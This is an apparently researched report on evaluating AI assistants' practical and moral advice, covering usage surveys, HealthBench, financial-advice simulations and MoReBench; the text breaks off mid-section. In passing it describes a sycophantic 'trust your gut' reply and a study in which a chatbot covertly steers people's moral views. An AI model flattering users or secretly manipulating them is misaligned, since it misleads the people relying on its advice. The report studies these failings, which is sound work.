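# Measuring the quality of moral and practical advice from AI assistants

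## What counts as advice, and what can be measured about it

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look things up and to write, but also to make decisions, such as whether to see a doctor about a rash, how much to pay into a pension, or whether to forgive a sister. Measuring the quality of this advice is harder than marking a quiz, because a careless measure gives credit to an answer that is persuasive but wrong, or one that looks precise but has no evidence to support its precision.

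### How many people ask

The companies that run AI assistants have the best counts of how often people ask for advice, because they can classify real conversations instead of relying on people's memories. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A model then picked out the conversations in which somebody asked what they themselves should do in their personal life. There were roughly 38,000 of these, or 6% of the filtered sample. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of them, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%.

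The figures for ChatGPT look far bigger, but they cover a broader category. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) lists "practical guidance" among the three most common topics, and Harvard Gazette (2025) puts its share at roughly 29% of messages. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the category includes custom workout plans, ideas for a hobby and tutoring. Help with algebra is not advice about a decision, so the narrower 6% is closer to the subject of this report. Even a few per cent is a lot of people, since ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

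Surveys count people instead of messages. In February 2026, 49% of the 5,119 US adults in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) said they use chatbots. Of those users, 42% (a fifth of all adults) use them for medical advice, and 20% (a tenth of all adults) for emotional support or advice. In Singapore, a survey of 3,713 people found that about one resident in five seeks personal advice from a chatbot (Ngo, 2026, *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots*).

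Estimates of how many people ask AI for financial advice differ widely. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) puts the share at more than half of adults in the United States and Britain. Morga (2026), in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*, reports a Gallup poll from the same spring in which only about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI. Differences in wording probably explain some of the gap. *AI Financial Advice* (2026), the working paper by Choukhmane, Akuzawa, Lin and de Silva that the MIT release describes, found that 48% of its respondents had used an AI tool for financial "advice or information" in the past three months, and "information" includes questions as basic as what an index fund is. The Gallup figure is the safer guide to how many people use AI for advice itself.

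Nobody seems to have a good figure for how often people ask chatbots for moral advice. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans about how often they do this, but the aim was to learn who does it more (more religious people do), not how common it is. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of participants said they ask a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never do. The sample had only 121 people, 43% of whom used chatbots several times a day, so we can infer little about the public from it. Counting conversations by topic would miss much of the moral advice people seek. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who kept coming back to ask "am I doing the right thing" about their spending, dating and career choices, sometimes over 200 exchanges or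 more, while the assistant told them what they "should" and "must" do. A classifier would file most of these conversations under money, relationships or work.

### Advice, and its neighbours

Advice is a recommendation, or help with reasoning, for someone who must decide what to do. Suppose a woman cannot stand her new manager, has three months of savings, and is thinking of resigning. She is asking for advice if she asks whether to resign or wants help thinking it through. Asking how much notice her contract requires is a request for information, and asking for a resignation letter is a request to have a task done.

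The usage studies define advice differently. OpenAI (2026) sorts messages into "asking" (seeking information or advice to be better informed or decide better), "doing" (having ChatGPT perform a task) and "expressing" (neither). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the shares at 49%, 40% and 11%, and the company takes the first as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. It may be right, but "asking" includes plain look-ups as well as advice, so the 49% doesn't measure how much advice people seek. Anthropic's researchers use a narrower definition that excludes requests for objective information or for opinions in general terms. Any such boundary will be somewhat blurry, since an assistant that answers the question about the notice period and adds that leaving before March would forfeit the annual bonus has started to advise.

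Persuasion can be hard to tell from advice because the two can read the same. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to push people's moral ratings up or down. They told it to keep a respectful, neutral tone, restate the other person's reasons before adding a new perspective, admit uncertainty about facts, and never reveal which way it was steering. Most of these instructions could describe a good adviser, but the chatbot was persuading rather than advising because the direction was fixed beforehand. A useful test is whether the recommendation would have changed if the facts or the person's own aims had been different, as advice would. An adviser may try to convince, and often should, so the fact that a text moves people isn't evidence for or against its being advice.

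Practical advice is about how to reach an aim the person already has, and some ways of reaching it work better than others. For example, someone who wants to retire at 65 might ask whether to pay down the mortgage or put more into a pension. Moral advice is about what a person ought to do when duties, interests or values conflict. Suppose an engineer finds out that a close friend at work has been faking safety checks, and the friend would lose his job if the engineer reported it. Information about reporting procedures can't settle what the engineer owes to the friend and what to the people who rely on those checks.

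In the second case, it is much less clear what would count as a right answer. In their first study, for example, Zheng and colleagues asked people whether chatbots are trusted authorities for giving "accurate" moral advice. In their second, they dropped "accurate" to better fit what seeking advice is like.

Many real questions are both practical and moral. Suppose a man asks whether to move his 84-year-old mother into a care home. The practical questions include how likely she is to fall again, what the home costs, how long the money will last, and whether a daily carer would be enough. These have answers, or at least probabilities. The decision is also a moral one, because she has said she wants to die in her own house, he once promised her that she would, and his sister, who lives nearby, is worn out from looking after her. An assistant could get every cost right but treat the promise as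 a sentimental detail, or handle the promise tactfully but be wrong about the money. A single overall mark wouldn't show which had happened, so an evaluator does better to mark the practical and moral parts separately.

### The text, the judgment and the outcome

An evaluator can measure three things about a piece of advice. The first is whether the text makes true claims, covers what matters, and is safe. The second is the advice's effect on the person's judgment, measured by comparing their beliefs or intentions after reading it with those they had before, or with those of similar people who never read it. The third is what happens after the person acts.

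Advice can easily be good as text and still have no effect on the reader's judgment. Suppose the woman with the bad manager asks, "Should I hand in my notice on Friday?" One assistant replies that quitting without good cause usually rules out unemployment benefit in the United States, and that a job search can easily outlast three months of savings. It adds that she could look for work while still employed or ask for a transfer, and that in the end the decision depends on her priorities. A careers adviser would score this reply well. She skims it, stops at "your priorities", and resigns on Friday as she had always meant to.

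Another assistant replies, "Trust your gut. Three months is plenty, and nobody regrets leaving a toxic boss." This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts warrant. Anthropic gives the nearly identical example of telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". The careers adviser would fail this reply, but it leads a wavering woman to make up her mind, so it scores much higher than the careful answer on a measure of influence.

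A single outcome is mostly luck. If a former colleague happens to offer her a better job the following week, the reckless answer will look excellent judged by its outcome. To learn much from outcomes, an evaluator needs many people and a comparison group who got different advice or none.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a UK AI Security Institute trial that measured the advice itself, whether people followed it, and whether they were better off afterwards. The advice was rarely unsafe, and about three-quarters of participants said they had followed it, but weeks later they were no better off than people who had chatted with a bot about their hobbies. Most evaluations measure only the advice itself. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, whom the person would have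 asked instead, or what they did afterwards.

Asking people how much they liked advice is not enough, because their ratings can be a poor guide to how the advice affects their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking with a language model, after talking with another person, or without advice. They preferred the model's advice to the human's, and also judged it more sycophantic. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and no two of these differed reliably. The evidence that advice made no difference is modest (the data fitted "no difference" only about two to six times better than the alternative), so a small effect is possible.

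### Six words for describing an answer

Imagine that the first assistant had added one more sentence: "You'll very likely have a comparable job within eleven weeks."

Accuracy is whether that claim agrees with a reference standard, which is whatever the evaluator uses to judge whether an answer is right. The standard might be a known fact, a panel of experts, a formal model or, as here, what later happens. Confidence is how sure the adviser sounds or says it is, which the words "very likely" express in this sentence. Calibration is how well confidence matches the truth over many claims. If a well-calibrated assistant says it is "80% sure" of each of a hundred claims, about eighty should turn out true. A single claim can't show whether an assistant is well calibrated.

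Specificity is how exact, concrete or fitted to the person the advice is. "Eleven weeks" is very specific, which can be good. But if the assistant's evidence supports only "somewhere between one month and six", then "eleven weeks" is false precision, meaning that it is more exact than the evidence justifies.

Uptake is how far the recipient's judgment or action moves towards the advice. If advice lowers her estimate of how long she will be out of work from six months to four, her uptake is two months. Researchers often express uptake as a share of the gap between the original estimate and the advice, which they call the weight of advice. High uptake is desirable only when the advice is accurate. Persuasiveness is a property of the text, and means its power to move people towards its conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is right.

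### Why the person asking cannot check

Most people ask for advice because they lack the knowledge to answer the question themselves, and they would need the same knowledge to judge the reply. Waiting to see how things turn out is only a limited help, because the result may take years to arrive, as with a pension. People also see only the results of the choice they made, so someone who resigns from a job never finds out how staying would have gone.

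A second opinion would help, and in 22% of the guidance conversations Anthropic studied, people mentioned having sought other support, from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. But Anthropic also found people who said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

The people least able to check advice may also get worse advice, since someone who doesn't know what to mention in a question is unlikely to notice what is missing from the answer. The MIT researchers had 1,000 people write questions to a financial adviser, gave the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated the results of following the recommendations from age 22 to 90. With income and investment returns held equal, questions from people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 (about 4%) less wealth at age 60 than questions from people with high literacy.

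When people have little else to go on, they judge advice mostly by whether it is fluent, detailed and confident. These signs are somewhat useful with human advisers, because a person who doesn't know the subject tends to hesitate, stay vague or run out of things to say. A language model can produce a fluent paragraph with a figure in it whether or not it has any basis for the figure, so the signs are much less useful for judging its advice.

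In the Gallup poll, only 3% of US adults said they trust AI "a great deal" on managing money, and about three in ten had at least some confidence in it. This general wariness doesn't protect people much from bad advice, because they still have to judge whether a particular answer is good.

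## Choosing the questions and the standard for practical advice

If people can't check the advice they get, an evaluator has to check it for them. The evaluator must choose a set of questions and a reference standard, and a poor choice of either can give a bad adviser a high score.

### Real questions and invented ones

Experts who invent test questions tend to state the person's age, income and symptoms, and to ask for one thing. Ordinary people leave out most of these details. The people who wrote requests for *AI Financial Advice* described their finances in 43 words on average, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* gives a typical request, in which someone asks where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards without mentioning their age, their debts or what the money is for. An assistant that does well on complete questions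 may do badly on this request.

Conversation logs are the most realistic source of questions, but AI companies hold most of them, and an evaluator usually can't go back and ask the user for missing facts. The economists instead asked people to write about their finances, spending and investments, which produced comparable requests in people's own words. This lost some realism, since respondents wrote to an imagined adviser and never had a conversation with it. The sample also had too few people over 70 and too few of the lowest earners.

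Some evaluators choose questions partly for their difficulty. OpenAI did this for *HealthBench Professional*, a benchmark of tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, by favouring examples that are difficult for its current models. Hard questions help tell strong models apart, but scores on them are weak evidence of how well a model handles everyday questions. Published questions also become less useful over time, because later models may have been trained on them. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which draws on online medical consultations, is designed to avoid this.

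Asking each question several times is worthwhile because an evaluator who asks only once could easily mistake variation in one assistant's answers for a difference between two assistants. When the economists sent the same request to GPT-5.2 five times, its recommended spending for the year had a typical standard deviation of about $3,200, and its recommended share of savings in stocks varied by 6.5 percentage points. Only a small part of this variation came from converting the text into numbers.

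### Missing facts and one-sided stories

Suppose a woman asks an assistant which painkiller to take for a headache. The assistant could guess or ask whether she is pregnant, what other medicines she takes and whether she has hit her head, since the answer depends on all three.

A clarifying question can be a good answer if different replies to it would lead to different advice. If a user asks about a headache, asking whether she has injured her head meets this standard, but asking what she does for a living probably doesn't. The assistant should also tell her anything that can't wait, such as to get emergency help if the pain was sudden and severe, because she may never write back. To mark such an answer fairly, the evaluator can prepare the missing facts in advance, supply them when the assistant asks, and mark the advice that follows. If the evaluator marks only the first reply against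 a list of recommendations, an assistant that guesses will score higher than one that asks.

Current models seem weak at asking for missing information. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to seek information among 13 kinds of clinical error. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Japanese versions of 79 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's main health benchmark. Among five areas, the models scored lowest on context awareness, averaging 0.38 out of 1. This area covers fitting the answer to the person's situation and asking for what is missing.

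One-sided accounts are harder to handle, because the user may not know that anything is missing. For a quarrel between flatmates over the heating bill, an evaluator can write a full account, then write a request from each flatmate that omits what that person would leave out. If the assistant tells each flatmate that the other is being unreasonable, it is siding with whoever asks. A good adviser would give them both advice that still made sense if they showed it to each other.

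### Known answers, expert panels and outcomes

Some questions have a known answer that the evaluator can look up, such as how much notice a contract requires. These are easy to mark, with little room for dispute. But most advice goes beyond such facts, and the facts change with time and place. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain came from Brazil. When Hisada and colleagues gave it to Claude Opus 5.5 in Japanese, the answer was to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. This answer scored 0.51 under criteria that the researchers had only translated, partly because they included points for Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 after Japanese physicians adapted the criteria.

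Evaluators often use an expert panel for questions with no answer to look up. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged whether each answer met each criterion, without seeing one another's judgments, and the majority decided. Independence matters because panelists who confer first may just follow the most senior member.

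Experts disagree a lot even on narrow points. Pairs of physicians working with Hisada's team agreed on 76% of 911 judgments about whether an answer met a criterion. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.51, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A majority vote hides this disagreement, because a criterion that splits the panel two to one gets the same label as one on which everyone agrees. Evaluators would do better to record how the panel split. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong if its whole profession relies on the same rule of thumb.

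People care about the realised outcome, but it is a noisy standard for judging advice. Suppose a woman who can afford to lose £100 is offered one draw from a bag of six red balls and four blue ones. She wins £100 if the ball is red and loses £100 if it is blue. Her average gain is 0.6 × £100 − 0.4 × £100 = £20, so "take the bet" is good advice. She will still lose four times in ten, and judging by the outcome would then wrongly favour the advice not to bet.

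One outcome is weak evidence of an adviser's quality. Suppose an evaluator thinks an adviser is equally likely to be a good one, who recommends bets like this, or a poor one, who recommends coin tosses that gain nothing on average. If one recommended bet loses, the chance that the adviser is the good one falls from 50% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or 44%. A win would have raised it to only 55%. Even if each adviser recommended 100 bets, the poor one would win at least as many as the good one about 9% of the time.

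It is therefore better to judge a decision by what the person could have known at the time about their options, the probabilities and what they wanted. Outcomes are still needed to check the probabilities. If the bag actually held six blue balls, enough draws would reveal the error, but careful reasoning from the wrong numbers would not.

### Financial advice and the life-cycle model

A formal model of good decisions describes a person's aims and risks mathematically and calculates the best choice. *AI Financial Advice* uses a life-cycle model, which treats a life as a series of yearly choices about how much to spend and save, and where to put the savings. The simulated people retire at 65. Each year they may change jobs, lose a job, or see their investments rise or fall, with probabilities based on US data.

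The best plan in the model gives the person the most satisfaction from spending, on average, over their whole life. An extra dollar is worth more in a lean year than in a rich one, so the plan keeps spending fairly steady even when income varies. Two numbers describe the person's preferences: risk aversion and the discount factor, which is the value of satisfaction next year relative to the same satisfaction now.

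For each simulated person in each year, the economists drew a request from a survey respondent of similar age, income and job status, and replaced the figures in it with the simulated person's own. They sent the request to GPT-5.2, and a second model turned the advice into dollar amounts. In one example, a 26-year-old with $62,223 after tax and $24,380 saved wanted to go out more without draining their savings. GPT-5.2 suggested a separate account for fun and investing perhaps 15–25% of gross pay. The second model translated this into spending $44,378 and putting $5,400 into safe assets and $12,445 into diversified stock funds. The simulation then drew a pay rise and that year's investment returns, and repeated the process for age 27.

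The economists did this for 1,000 simulated lives. They also calculated the model's best plan for people with exactly the same luck, so differences between the plan and the advice didn't come from one group having better markets.

On the broad principles, the advice agreed with the model and was better than what people do now. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000. Following the advice every year would have put nearly everyone into the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, and left almost everyone with at least $10,000 by age 30. The share in stocks fell after about age 45, in line with the theory. Gemini 3 Flash and the later GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

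The advice was worse when circumstances changed. Losing a job cut simulated income by roughly half, and the recommended spending fell by about as much, even for people with plenty of savings. In the model, these people drew on their savings and barely cut their spending.

GPT-5.2 also rarely recommended rebalancing, which means buying or selling to bring a portfolio back to its intended mix. If rising prices push the share in stocks from 60% to 65%, the investor in the economic model sells some stock. GPT-5.2's advice mostly left the changed mix alone, apparently because it covered where to put new savings but not what to do with existing ones. Earlier research found about half as much inertia in real households.

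More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings a year, in line with a rule of thumb that many financial advisers use. A panel of advisers might well have marked this advice as correct, even though the model's retirees almost never withdrew so little.

The wording of the request made a large difference to the advice. The March 2026 draft of *AI Financial Advice* tested an "academic" prompt that gave the person's full finances, stated assumptions about taxes and investment returns, and asked for professional life-cycle planning. This prompt reduced the share of withdrawals at or below 4% from 98% to 9%. It also made spending steadier after a job loss, but it did not improve rebalancing.

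The economists took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by about half a percentage point in a single year. What women chose to write in their requests lowered it by about one point more. Some difference might be justified, since women live longer on average, but Choukhmane told Vereckey that there is no accepted framework for how advice should vary between groups.

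### If the economic model is the wrong standard

The economists warn that exact recommendations depend on the details of their model, so when they compare the advice with people's current behaviour, they rely only on principles that hold across many versions of the model. Some of the apparent failures might not count as failures under different assumptions.

Slow withdrawal in retirement is an example. Everyone in the simulation dies by 90, so nobody needs savings beyond that age, and the model leaves out housing and insurance. A real retiree who withdraws 4% a year may be guarding against risks that the model omits, or may want to leave something to their children (though hardly any respondents mentioned this). The advice for people in their twenties is also open to dispute. Under the model, they should invest heavily in stocks, while GPT-5.2 told them to build a safe emergency fund first.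 Other economic models, which add a cost of entering the stock market or a link between wages and stock prices, can justify holding fewer stocks when young.

The job-loss result is harder to excuse. About 84% of GPT-5.2's answers mentioned keeping accessible savings, usually as an emergency fund. Halving someone's spending after a job loss, while that fund is still there, makes little sense under almost any theory. The result was similar when the economists gave GPT-5.2 the person's full finances, so missing facts don't explain it.

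The choice of standard also affects how to read the wealth gaps between groups. Requests from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to nearly $100,000 less wealth at 60 than requests from people who had, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended that they save less. The economists also estimated which preferences would make GPT-5.2's advice optimal in their model, and got a discount factor of 1.034, meaning that satisfaction next year counts for more than the same satisfaction now. By this standard, GPT-5.2 generally recommends saving too much, so the group with less wealth may have received the better advice. However, people may save less than they are advised to, in which case a high target could lead to about the right amount.

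The academic prompt's success should also be discounted, because the prompt gave GPT-5.2 many of the formal model's assumptions. Some of the improvement is therefore just agreement about the premises. An evaluator who uses a formal model should try several reasonable versions, and count advice as an error only if it does badly in all of them.

### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

Formal models suit questions about quantities. For most other practical advice, evaluators use rubrics, which let experts write their judgment down once so that a model grader can apply it thousands of times. (MoReBench does something similar for moral reasoning.)

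For each question, the experts write criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. They give positive weights to things a good answer should contain and negative weights to errors. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets, adds up their weights, and divides the total by the sum of all the positive weights.

Suppose someone asks two assistants, "My father is 71 and takes warfarin. His back is killing him. What can he take?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it can cause serious bleeding. The first replies, "Ibuprofen with food usually works well. Heat and a short walk help too. If his legs go numb or he can't pass urine, take him to hospital at once." The second warns against ibuprofen, suggests paracetamol if a pharmacist agrees, and gives the same emergency signs. The weights below are invented for illustration.

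| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen and similar drugs can cause bleeding with warfarin | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests paracetamol and a check with a doctor or pharmacist | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Names signs that need urgent care | +5 | Met | Met |
| Suggests heat or gentle movement | +2 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends ibuprofen or a similar drug | −9 | Met | Not met |
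| **Score** | **20 available** | **(5 + 2 − 9) ÷ 20 = −0.10** | **(8 + 5 + 5) ÷ 20 = 0.90** |

The first answer does worse than a blank page, which would score 0. That seems right, since it could put the father in hospital.

If the second answer had also given a dose of paracetamol ten times too high, it would still score 0.90, because no criterion mentions the dose. Adding a criterion for the correct dose would help, but a criterion that only asks for a specific figure can reward an invented one. Criteria that combine two requirements give no credit to an answer that meets only one. For example, an answer that suggested paracetamol without mentioning the pharmacist would get nothing for the suggestion. Hisada's physicians split up some criteria of this kind.

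### HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. OpenAI released it in May 2025 after working with 262 physicians in 60 countries (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI search summaries, with a median of 12 criteria for each. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

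A model grader is useful only if it marks as physicians would, and the percentage of verdicts on which they agree can be a misleading measure of this. If answers meet 90 of 100 criteria, a grader that marks every criterion "met" is right 90% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for a verdict is 2C / (2C + W + M), where C is the number of times the grader gives that verdict correctly, W is the number of times it gives it wrongly, and M is the number of times it fails to give it when it should. The grader that marks everything "met" gets 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

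GPT-4.1, which did the original marking, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The file of physician grades for checking a grader this way contains 60,896 grades of 29,511 answers, but it covers only the 34 criteria that HealthBench shares across conversations. In the study of Google's summaries, 85% of the criteria each belonged to only one conversation, and the file can't be used to check how well a grader handles those.

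Hisada and colleagues did check criteria of that kind. Their best grader, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.85 on a similar measure against physicians' settled verdicts, while pairs of individual physicians scored 0.76 against each other. This doesn't show that the grader has better judgment than a physician, because the researchers compared the grader with verdicts settled by a further review, but compared each physician with one colleague who might be wrong. The grader's score for a whole conversation was still off by 0.14 on average, so a result on one conversation means little. A stronger model isn't always a better grader, since GPT-6.1-Sol came last of the nine setups tested, at 0.80.

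Scores on the original HealthBench rose quickly. An OpenAI chart shows 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for the later o3, but 0% and 32% on a subset of 1,000 hard conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) warns that average scores hide weaknesses, since worst-case performance is about a third lower and models still handle emergencies unreliably. For HealthBench Professional, iatroX's *HealthBench Professional and the New Race to Benchmark Clinical AI Properly* cites OpenAI's figure of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians.

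The most recent results, from November 2026, are for the Japanese version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 0.63, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (0.61), GPT-6.1-Sol (0.57) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.49). These figures aren't comparable with the English ones, because physicians changed many of the criteria. The ranking also depends on what the user needs, since GPT-6.1-Sol was better than both Claude models at context awareness and communication.

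OpenAI has reported that models outscored physicians on both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. The models' written replies met more of the criteria, but the models might not do better in a consultation, where a doctor can examine the patient and ask questions.

The rubrics also contain mistakes. Over a third of the problems that Hisada's team corrected came from HealthBench itself and were unrelated to Japan. One rubric gave 7 points for stopping a medicine and deducted 10 for the same thing, so no answer could get full marks. Another deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions. The team found that these errors and the foreign assumptions together had only a modest effect on the ranking of models. Someone comparing assistants might therefore never notice them, but they matter a great deal to anyone using the rubric to decide whether a particular answer is safe.

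Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubrics catch dangerous errors. They had a model insert a single medical error into each of a set of answers that o3 had written to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie between the original answer and the altered one. Counting a tie as half, HealthBench's rubrics scored the original answer higher 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question, did little better than chance. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the clinicians agreed that these could change treatment.

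Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but an evaluator has to think of the error first. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results, using pairs that the rubric had scored equally. The checker selected the inserted error for checking in 89% of cases, and flagged it as unsupported in 88% of those. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody verified those claims, so the flags may include both false alarms and real mistakes by o3.

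## Scoring moral advice when people disagree about the answer

Medical facts were enough to score answers to the warfarin question, but they wouldn't be enough to score advice to the engineer whose friend fakes safety checks, or to the man who promised his mother she could die in her own house and is now thinking of moving her into a care home.

The simplest way to score moral advice is with a verdict key, which lists the right decision for each case. The assistant earns a mark each time it recommends the listed decision. This assumes there is an agreed answer. If thoughtful people are evenly split about the care home case, the key only records its author's opinion, and assistants earn marks for sharing it. Using a majority vote instead tests whether the assistant can predict what most people think. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that a system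 which perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

Giving up on standards is no better, because all advice would then count as equally good. Suppose one assistant tells the man to weigh his promise against his sister's exhaustion, and to find out whether a daily carer would be enough. Another tells him to say to his mother that she is staying at the home just for the weekend, and then leave her there. People who disagree about whether she should move can still agree that the advice to trick her is worse.

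*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and finds that most compared the models' answers with a supposed ground truth. It argues that reasonable people hold different moral views, so evaluators should judge whether an answer is reasonable and consistent instead of whether its verdict is right. This argument can rest on the claim that an evaluator who can't show which answer is right shouldn't mark down the other one. It doesn't need the stronger claim that there is no right answer, which disagreement doesn't prove, since people also disagree about plain facts.

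Deciding what counts as "reasonable" still depends partly on the evaluator's own opinions, though less than a verdict key does. Two evaluators who would make opposite decisions about the care home could both mark down an answer that never mentions the promise. They would find it much harder to agree on which of two careful answers was better, so this standard is more useful for ruling out bad advice than for ranking good advice.

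To handle moral disagreement, evaluators have tried keeping only the cases on which people agree, grading the reasoning, and checking that answers stay the same when irrelevant details change. Some philosophers would rather judge whether the assistant helps people decide by their own considered values.

### Keeping only the cases on which people agree

MoralChoice, a widely used set of short scenarios, separates easy cases from hard ones. It has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as choosing whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as deciding whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. An evaluator who uses only the easy cases avoids most disputes about the answers.

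Easy cases can still expose faults serious enough to rule a model out for advice on harder ones. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant stories, such as one about a foul smell, before the scenarios. On the low-ambiguity cases, unpleasant stories made the small model Llama 3.2 3B over 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose the action that followed the moral rule.

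People rarely need advice about cases on which almost everyone agrees. Hardly anyone asks an assistant whether to help someone who is bleeding in the road, and a model could get every such case right and still advise badly about the care home. Wide agreement can also be wrong, as it was in the many societies that accepted slavery. Agreed cases are therefore best used to set a minimum score that every assistant must reach, with no extra credit for exceeding it.

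### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to score moral reasoning. In 58.6% of its 1,000 dilemmas, a person needs advice, for example about whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In the others, an AI system must decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

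The team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write criteria for what good reasoning about each case should include or avoid. A second expert reviewed each list. Each list has between 20 and 49 criteria, for a total of 23,018. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). In the care home case, an expert might give +3 for recognising that the promise counts against the move, +2 for weighing it against the sister's exhaustion, and −3 for suggesting a trick.

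The scoring resembles HealthBench's, except that an answer also earns credit for each error it avoids. A blank answer would therefore score about 10 out of 100. The experts sorted their criteria into five dimensions. The table shows how many criteria 14 reasoning models satisfied on the 500 test cases.

| Dimension | What it covers | Share of criteria | Average satisfied | Lowest and highest model |
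|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Noticing the relevant considerations | 39% | 52.7% | 32.1%, 69.1% |
| Logical process | Weighing the considerations against each other | 24% | 47.9% | 26.9%, 65.1% |
| Helpful outcome | Making the options and their implications clear | 16% | 50.1% | 27.0%, 71.1% |
| Clear process | Setting out well-supported reasoning step by step | 13% | 53.6% | 32.1%, 71.0% |
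| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 8% | 81.1% | 72.0%, 85.5% |

(The paper's text gives lower averages for some dimensions, including 41.5% for logical process, but the individual models' figures produce the averages shown here.)

The models did far better at avoiding harm than at weighing considerations. The marking may explain part of this gap, since an answer can avoid many harms by saying very little. Scores had almost no correlation with the models' results in mathematics, coding, general reasoning or user preference, although 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. The largest model never came first within its family. When the team corrected for length, the largest came first in four of the five families, which suggests that smaller models had gained by writing more. The correction is crude because it halves a model's score if its text is twice as long.

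A marking scheme like this is only useful if it doesn't favour one verdict. To check, the team had experts write good, middling and poor reasoning for 30 cases, each time arguing for a randomly assigned decision. Other experts then wrote good reasoning for the opposite decision. The scores differed reliably by quality, but good reasoning got nearly the same score whichever decision it supported (0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect). Thirty cases could miss a modest bias, but this is decent evidence that an evaluator can mark moral reasoning without agreeing with the answer. Even the experts' best efforts, at around 500 words each, scored well below 1, so a model can also score well below 1 without being worse than an expert.

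The best objection to marking reasoning this way is that it rewards completeness more than judgment. A wise friend might say to the man, "You promised her. Could you live with breaking it?" That might be what he most needs to hear, but it would meet few of the twenty-odd criteria. An answer that mentioned every consideration but weighed them badly could score much higher. The criteria also reflect who wrote them. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) acknowledge in *MoReBench*, a summary for the company Scale AI, that the experts were mostly from Western countries.

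Another limitation is that the main results are based on the models' thinking traces, the notes a reasoning model writes before it answers, rather than the answers users read. For closed models, the team usually had only summaries of these traces. Claude Opus 4.1's traces satisfied just 32.3% of the criteria for a helpful outcome. One of them included a plan to provide a balanced analysis with practical solutions, so the user might still have received a good answer.

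### Do the rubrics undersell the models?

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the models' low scores result more from the test's design than from poor moral reasoning. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, while the models had written open answers, where a sensible writer would not include every relevant consideration. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write lists too. They then used MoReBench's model grader to judge, on 100 cases, how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists captured.

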